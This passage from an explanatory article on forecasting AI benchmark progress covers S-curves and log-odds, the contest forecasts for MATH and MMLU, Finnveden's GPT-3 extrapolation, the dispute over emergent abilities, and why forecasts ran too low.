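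| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | Yes | Write a paper fit for a leading journal | Arguably |

The Olympiad forecast was the clearest success. AI systems won gold in 2025 without solving the sixth and hardest problem, and in July 2026 several scored a perfect 42. In 2022, superforecasters had put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 2.3%.

Cotra's prediction about a journal paper is harder to judge. In the summer of 2026, AI agents settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions with computer-checked proofs. Cotra thought this met her prediction in spirit, but others doubted that an agent could explain its research well enough to write the paper by itself.

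Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The count gives only modest support for that. Her probabilities implied about five successes by the end of the year:

5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 5

By 13 August, 60% of the forecast period had passed, so a steady pace would have produced three. The table shows three, or four if the journal paper counts. Four would be a third faster than a steady pace.

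Progress also varied by area, which her summary does not show. Mathematics was well ahead of her forecast, while video and logistics were only roughly on track. She saw no sign that AI was close to organising a wedding, which she attributed to agents' poor reliability and judgement. She also noted that she had picked tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. Progress on her list may therefore have been faster than progress on work that is harder to define.

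## Could the pace have been predicted from past scores?

The pace could have been predicted only partly from past scores. A model's average score over many tests rises fairly smoothly with the amount of computation used to train it, so analysts can predict the average for somewhat larger models to within a few percentage points. Scores on single tests rise less regularly, especially while models still fail nearly every question, as they did on MATH in 2021. Analysts also can't tell from past scores when somebody will find a better training method.

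### S-curves and log-odds

As models improve, their scores on a test tend to follow an S-shaped curve, also called a sigmoid. Weak models answer almost nothing correctly, so early improvements barely register. Scores then climb quickly through the questions of middling difficulty, and flatten again when only the hardest or faultiest ones are left. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the curve with this formula:

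p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here p is the score as a fraction, C is the model's ability and D is the test's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope, α, depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can answer one of them will soon answer most, so the curve is steep.

Forecasters often convert scores to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, because this straightens the curve:

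ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(C − D)

If ability rises steadily, the log-odds of a correct answer form a straight line over time, which is easy to extend. A score that starts at 50% and gains one unit of log-odds at a time rises to 73%, 88% and then 95%. The last step adds only seven points but removes more than half of the remaining errors.

The formula assumes that scores can run from 0 to 100%, which is untrue of multiple-choice tests and tests with faulty answer keys. It also spaces scores by log-odds, but equal steps in log-odds are not necessarily equal steps in ability, as *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out.

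It is also hard to tell from the early part of an S-curve when it will flatten. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* accepts that no growth continues forever, but calls this an annoying talking point when people use it to dismiss a trend. In early 2026, researchers fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that the fastest growth had already passed. By 8 May, the record on METR's stricter version of the measure had doubled from its April level. Benchmark scores are easier to fit in this respect because, unlike time horizons, they have a maximum.

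### The contest forecasts in log-odds

The table converts the 2021 contestants' forecasts for June 2022 into log-odds, along with the 2025 forecast for SWE-bench Verified.

| Test | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Forecast rise in log-odds | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 6.9 | 12.7 | 50.3 | 0.67 | 2.61 |
| MMLU, from GPT-3 | 43.9 | 57.1 | 67.5 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| MMLU, from UnifiedQA | 48.9 | 57.1 | 67.5 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
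| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 | 1.06 | 0.51 |

On MATH, the actual rise was nearly four times the forecast rise. On MMLU, the ratio depends on the starting score. The actual rise was nearly twice the forecast rise counting from GPT-3's few-shot score, more than twice counting from UnifiedQA's, and more than four times counting from the 53.9% that *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* lists for a fine-tuned GPT-3. The gap between the forecast and the result, which doesn't depend on the starting score, was far larger on MATH (1.94) than on MMLU (0.44).

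On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast rise was twice the actual one. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, some respondents had placed the test on the steep part of its S-curve, but how far the score would rise depended on where the curve would level off. If faulty tasks limited scores to 90%, adjusting the formula for that limit makes the forecast rise about three times the actual one.

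The 2021 contestants had no past trend in MATH scores to extend, because the test was five months old and only its designers' results were available. The trend with model size implied extremely slow progress. The history of other tests was a better guide. On LAMBADA, a 2016 test of guessing the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of release, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds and almost the same as on MATH. *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* mentions another test on which scores went from 67% to 86% in a month or two, then took four months to pass 90%. Early jumps like these are plausible on any new test, because the first scores usually come from designers who have tried only a few methods. One or two precedents were a reason to give a jump on MATH more than a tiny probability, though they don't show that it was likely.

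By July 2022 there were enough scores to extrapolate a trend, but its accuracy would have been mixed. On MATH, a straight line in log-odds through the earlier scores of 6.9% and 50.3% predicts 88% for June 2023, but the actual score was 69.6%. On MMLU, a line through the few-shot scores of GPT-3 and Chinchilla predicts 81%, and the actual score was 86.4%. This method would have easily beaten the Hypermind contestants on MMLU but lost to them on MATH.

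### Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT-3

In late 2020, Lukas Finnveden tried to predict how larger versions of GPT-3 would score. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, he used the results that Brown and colleagues had published for eight models of different sizes. Their tests fell into 11 categories, including translation, reading comprehension, Winograd schemas, SuperGLUE and arithmetic. He worked as follows:

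1. He rescaled the scores so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the highest achievable score. Where a human score existed, he assumed that the maximum was about five points above it.
2. He plotted the scores against each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in unfamiliar text. He avoided plotting them against size because all eight models had trained on the same amount of text, which made the small ones unusually good for their size.
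3. He fitted straight lines and sigmoids to the results.
4. He used OpenAI's scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to model size and training data, to estimate how much computation a given score would require.

GPT-3's scores were roughly in line with the smaller models' results. Finnveden estimated that nearly perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times as much computation as GPT-3, at a cost of about $1 billion, and would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times were enough. He thought models using 2020 methods would more likely than not reach such scores with 100,000 to a million times as much, and he expected better software to reduce that about tenfold. He considered sigmoid curves more sensible than straight lines for extrapolation, but thought their predicted scores were more likely to be too low than too high.

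These predictions were about computation. To turn them into dates, a forecaster would also have had to predict how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast methods and hardware would improve.

A language researcher objected in the comments that high scores would be weak evidence that models could do useful work. People disagree about many SuperGLUE questions, so a model can match the human score by choosing any plausible answer. A fine-tuned T5 had already nearly reached that score but had not transformed the economy. Finnveden replied that a model given only a few examples has little chance to learn a test's quirks, so its successes are more likely to carry over to other tasks. The objection limits what his forecasts imply about the economy but doesn't affect their accuracy about scores.

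The first check came in April 2022 with Google's PaLM, which used about eight times as much training computation as GPT-3. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden found that PaLM's average score was exactly on trend. PaLM was above the trend on SuperGLUE, on trend for common sense and reading, and below it on Winograd schemas, factual questions and sentence completion. He warned against making much of the average because it weighted every category equally. PaLM should also have been above a trend based on 2020 methods, because methods had improved over the following two years, and the Chinchilla results had shown that the scaling laws he used did not describe the most efficient way to train.

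GPT-4 used roughly 60 times as much computation as GPT-3, by an outside estimate. When Finnveden added GPT-4 to his analysis in 2023, he could compare scores on only four tests. It scored above trend on AI2 ARC, on trend on HellaSwag, and below trend on WinoGrande and DROP, and the average was again on trend. GPT-4 almost matched people on HellaSwag but trailed them by about 15 points on DROP, which fits his view that a hundredfold increase in computation would not be enough for nearly perfect scores on every test.

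### Averages are easier to predict than single tasks

David Owen tested this kind of extrapolation on more models in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). He collected BIG-bench and MMLU results for 36 model sizes from 11 families, over a 100,000-fold range of computation. He fitted curves to the smaller models' scores and checked how well the curves predicted the scores of larger models he had left out.

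Sigmoid curves fitted to the average scores of smaller models predicted the scores of models with up to ten times as much computation, with an average error of 6 percentage points. Over half of individual BIG-bench tasks could be predicted with an error below 10%, but some errors were much larger, particularly on multiple-choice tasks. The method needed models that had already made some progress, so it was poorly suited to MATH in 2021, when the score was 6.9%.

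Owen's test was easier than real forecasting in one respect. He knew how much computation the larger models had used, whereas a forecaster would have had to guess.

A year earlier, *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* had reached a more pessimistic conclusion about individual tasks. It compared each task's gain in score from a small model to one with 7 billion parameters with its gain from that model to DeepMind's Gopher, which has 280 billion. The correlation between the two gains was about zero on both BIG-bench and MMLU, and converting the Gopher scores to log-odds did not change this.

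Critics replied that small models were close to guessing on MMLU, so differences between their scores were mostly noise. Noise in the middle model's score also lowers the correlation between the two gains, because a lucky score makes the first gain look larger and the second smaller. A correlation of zero could therefore mean that some tasks did improve faster than others but noise hid the pattern. S-curves can lower the correlation too, because a task may improve steeply at one step and have little room left at the next. Owen attributes the earlier pessimism to analysts having compared only a small number of models.

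Newer studies have tried to make forecasts less dependent on any one test. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate every model's ability and every test's difficulty on a single scale. Because the tests overlap, the scale continues after an old test saturates. The best models' ability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A straight line drawn in September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared and ruined forecasts for some tests, would have only slightly underestimated the following year's overall progress.

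Ho and colleagues also found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 from about April 2024. Their detection method isn't very reliable, since it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulations that had none. They also suspect that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests, for which most of the data come from the flat, early part of the curve.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) uses a similar method with two steps. It first extrapolates a general measure of ability, such as a model's rating from users' comparisons, along a straight line. It then uses an S-curve to convert that measure into a score on a particular test. In principle, this method could forecast scores on a test with few results, if the S-curve is right.

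*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that models trained with similar amounts of computation can differ widely on reasoning or following instructions, partly because of their training data and later fine-tuning. The score that developers can attain changes more regularly with the amount of pretraining, following a sigmoid. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that the usual curves are too rigid because they assume that a model's average loss is enough to predict its score on every task.

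Measures tailored to a task predict its scores better than computation or loss does. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicted final scores on ten benchmarks from results about one eighteenth of the way through a training run. The typical error was 5.5 points using computation, 5.9 using loss and 2.4 using the tailored measures. But these predictions stayed within a single run, where the method and data are known, so they avoid the hardest part of forecasting what other laboratories will do.

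### Real jumps or all-or-nothing scoring?

Some scores stay near zero as models grow, then rise suddenly. GPT-3's scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words did this, although most of its other scores rose smoothly. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if models do no better than chance up to a certain scale and much better beyond it. If such jumps are common, nobody can predict large models' abilities by testing small ones.

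Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how answers were scored. Suppose a problem has ten steps, a model gets each one right with probability q, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. If mistakes are independent, the model's expected score is q¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each step right | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
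| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The model improves steadily, but its score barely changes until q passes about 70%, then rises sharply. Under these assumptions, a rise from 6.9% to 50.3% on MATH would require q to increase from about 77% to 93%, while the contestants' forecast of 12.7% would require 81%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that many published jumps became smooth curves when they used measures that give partial credit. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they still accepted that some jumps might be real.

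GPT-3's jump on arithmetic and scrambled words may have had a different cause. Finnveden thought these were narrow tasks that a model does well on once it has learned the trick. A commenter blamed GPT-3's use of tokens, which hide individual letters and digits, so the model would first have to work out how its tokens are spelled. The commenter predicted that a model reading single characters would improve much more smoothly.

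Partial credit doesn't remove every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues tested their models at different points during training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. Accuracy, the probability given to the right answer, and the Brier score all stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level, then improved. They therefore proposed defining emergent abilities by a model's loss instead of its size, as *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) recounts. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also concludes that continuous measures smooth some jumps but not all. In some experiments, models that differ only in their random starting point fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without, so a smooth average can hide a sudden change in each model.

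Both sides have evidence, and the answer varies by task. In either case, forecasters can infer little from a score near zero about how close a model is to succeeding. Partial-credit measures can sometimes give an earlier warning if someone collects them.

The dispute does not explain most of the surprise on MATH. PaLM's scores on the test rose gradually with model size, from 1.5% to 4.4% to 8.8%. If the log-odds of a correct answer had kept rising with size at the rate of the last step, PaLM would have needed nearly 1,000 times as many parameters to reach 50.3%. Minerva reached that score with no more parameters than the largest PaLM, mainly through mathematical training data and voting among its sampled answers, so even a perfect forecast of how scores grow with size would have missed it.

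### Which tests people choose and remember

Finnveden noted that the GPT-3 tests gave similar results partly because researchers had selected them for being "appropriately difficult for current language models". The commenter who questioned his economic conclusions added that a popular test has to be easy to use and likely to reward small improvements. Researchers ignore a test that is too hard for anyone to make progress on, and one that is too easy soon becomes useless.

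This choice shortens the apparent life of a test. If models gain one unit of log-odds a year, the best score on a test will rise from 50% to 90% in 2.2 years. Starting from 10%, it would take 4.4 years to reach 90%, and from 1%, 6.8 years. If researchers keep choosing tests in the middle of the curve, those tests will therefore saturate quickly even if ability rises at a constant, moderate rate.

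Bowman's objection to tests built from a model's failures matters here too, because the first gains on such a test partly undo the filtering.

The tests people remember are also a biased sample, because papers and news reports discuss tests that models have mastered, such as GLUE and MATH, more than ones that never became popular. But published scores on unpopular tests are often out of date, so including them could make progress look slower than it is. A fair estimate would require running current models on a random sample of old tests.

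Selection can't explain everything. FrontierMath started at about 2%, near the bottom of the curve, yet models solved nearly all of its hardest tier within two years. The 2021 contest fixed its four benchmarks in advance, so nobody could have picked them afterwards for their surprising results. But its organiser had helped create MATH and MMLU, so the four weren't a random sample.

If researchers tend to choose tests that models are about to master, rapid saturation is weaker evidence of rapid progress in AI generally. But forecasters could have known about this tendency and expected models to master popular tests quickly, so it is a poor excuse for predicting low scores. Selective attention can also exaggerate how often forecasters are surprised, if people mostly discuss the forecasts that failed.

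### Poor forecasting or a run of breakthroughs?

Forecasts may have been too low because forecasters misread the evidence, or because researchers made more discoveries than anyone could reasonably have expected. Comparing people who had the same information can separate these explanations. In 2022, Steinhardt and Metaculus users came close on MMLU, while the Hypermind contestants missed badly despite having a month longer, so poor forecasting is the better explanation for the contestants' miss.

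The 2021 MATH forecast is a harder case because no obvious trend led to 50% and the methods that produced that score were new. A median far below the result was therefore understandable, but the range should have been wider, because scores on other new tests had jumped before.

A longer record would help, but only if it covers several independent changes of method. If forecasts are unbiased, a breakthrough should leave some results above the median, and years without one should leave others below it. The formal forecasts since 2021 cover perhaps two major changes, the mathematical training and voting behind Minerva and the reasoning training behind o1. Even unbiased forecasts would be too low both times with probability

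0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

if the two results were independent, so two misses are weak evidence of a lasting bias, however many benchmarks each change affected. Forecasts for 2025, when reasoning training was already known, were much closer and included one clear overestimate. That fits the idea that new methods caused much of the earlier error, although different people made those forecasts.

Conditional questions would provide the most direct evidence. Organisers could ask forecasters what score they expect if training computation rises tenfold and methods stay the same, what they expect if a new method appears, and how likely each case is. If the conditional forecasts were accurate but forecasters repeatedly gave new methods too low a probability, they would have underestimated how often research produces new methods. If their forecasts were wrong even when methods stayed the same, they would have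 misread past scores.
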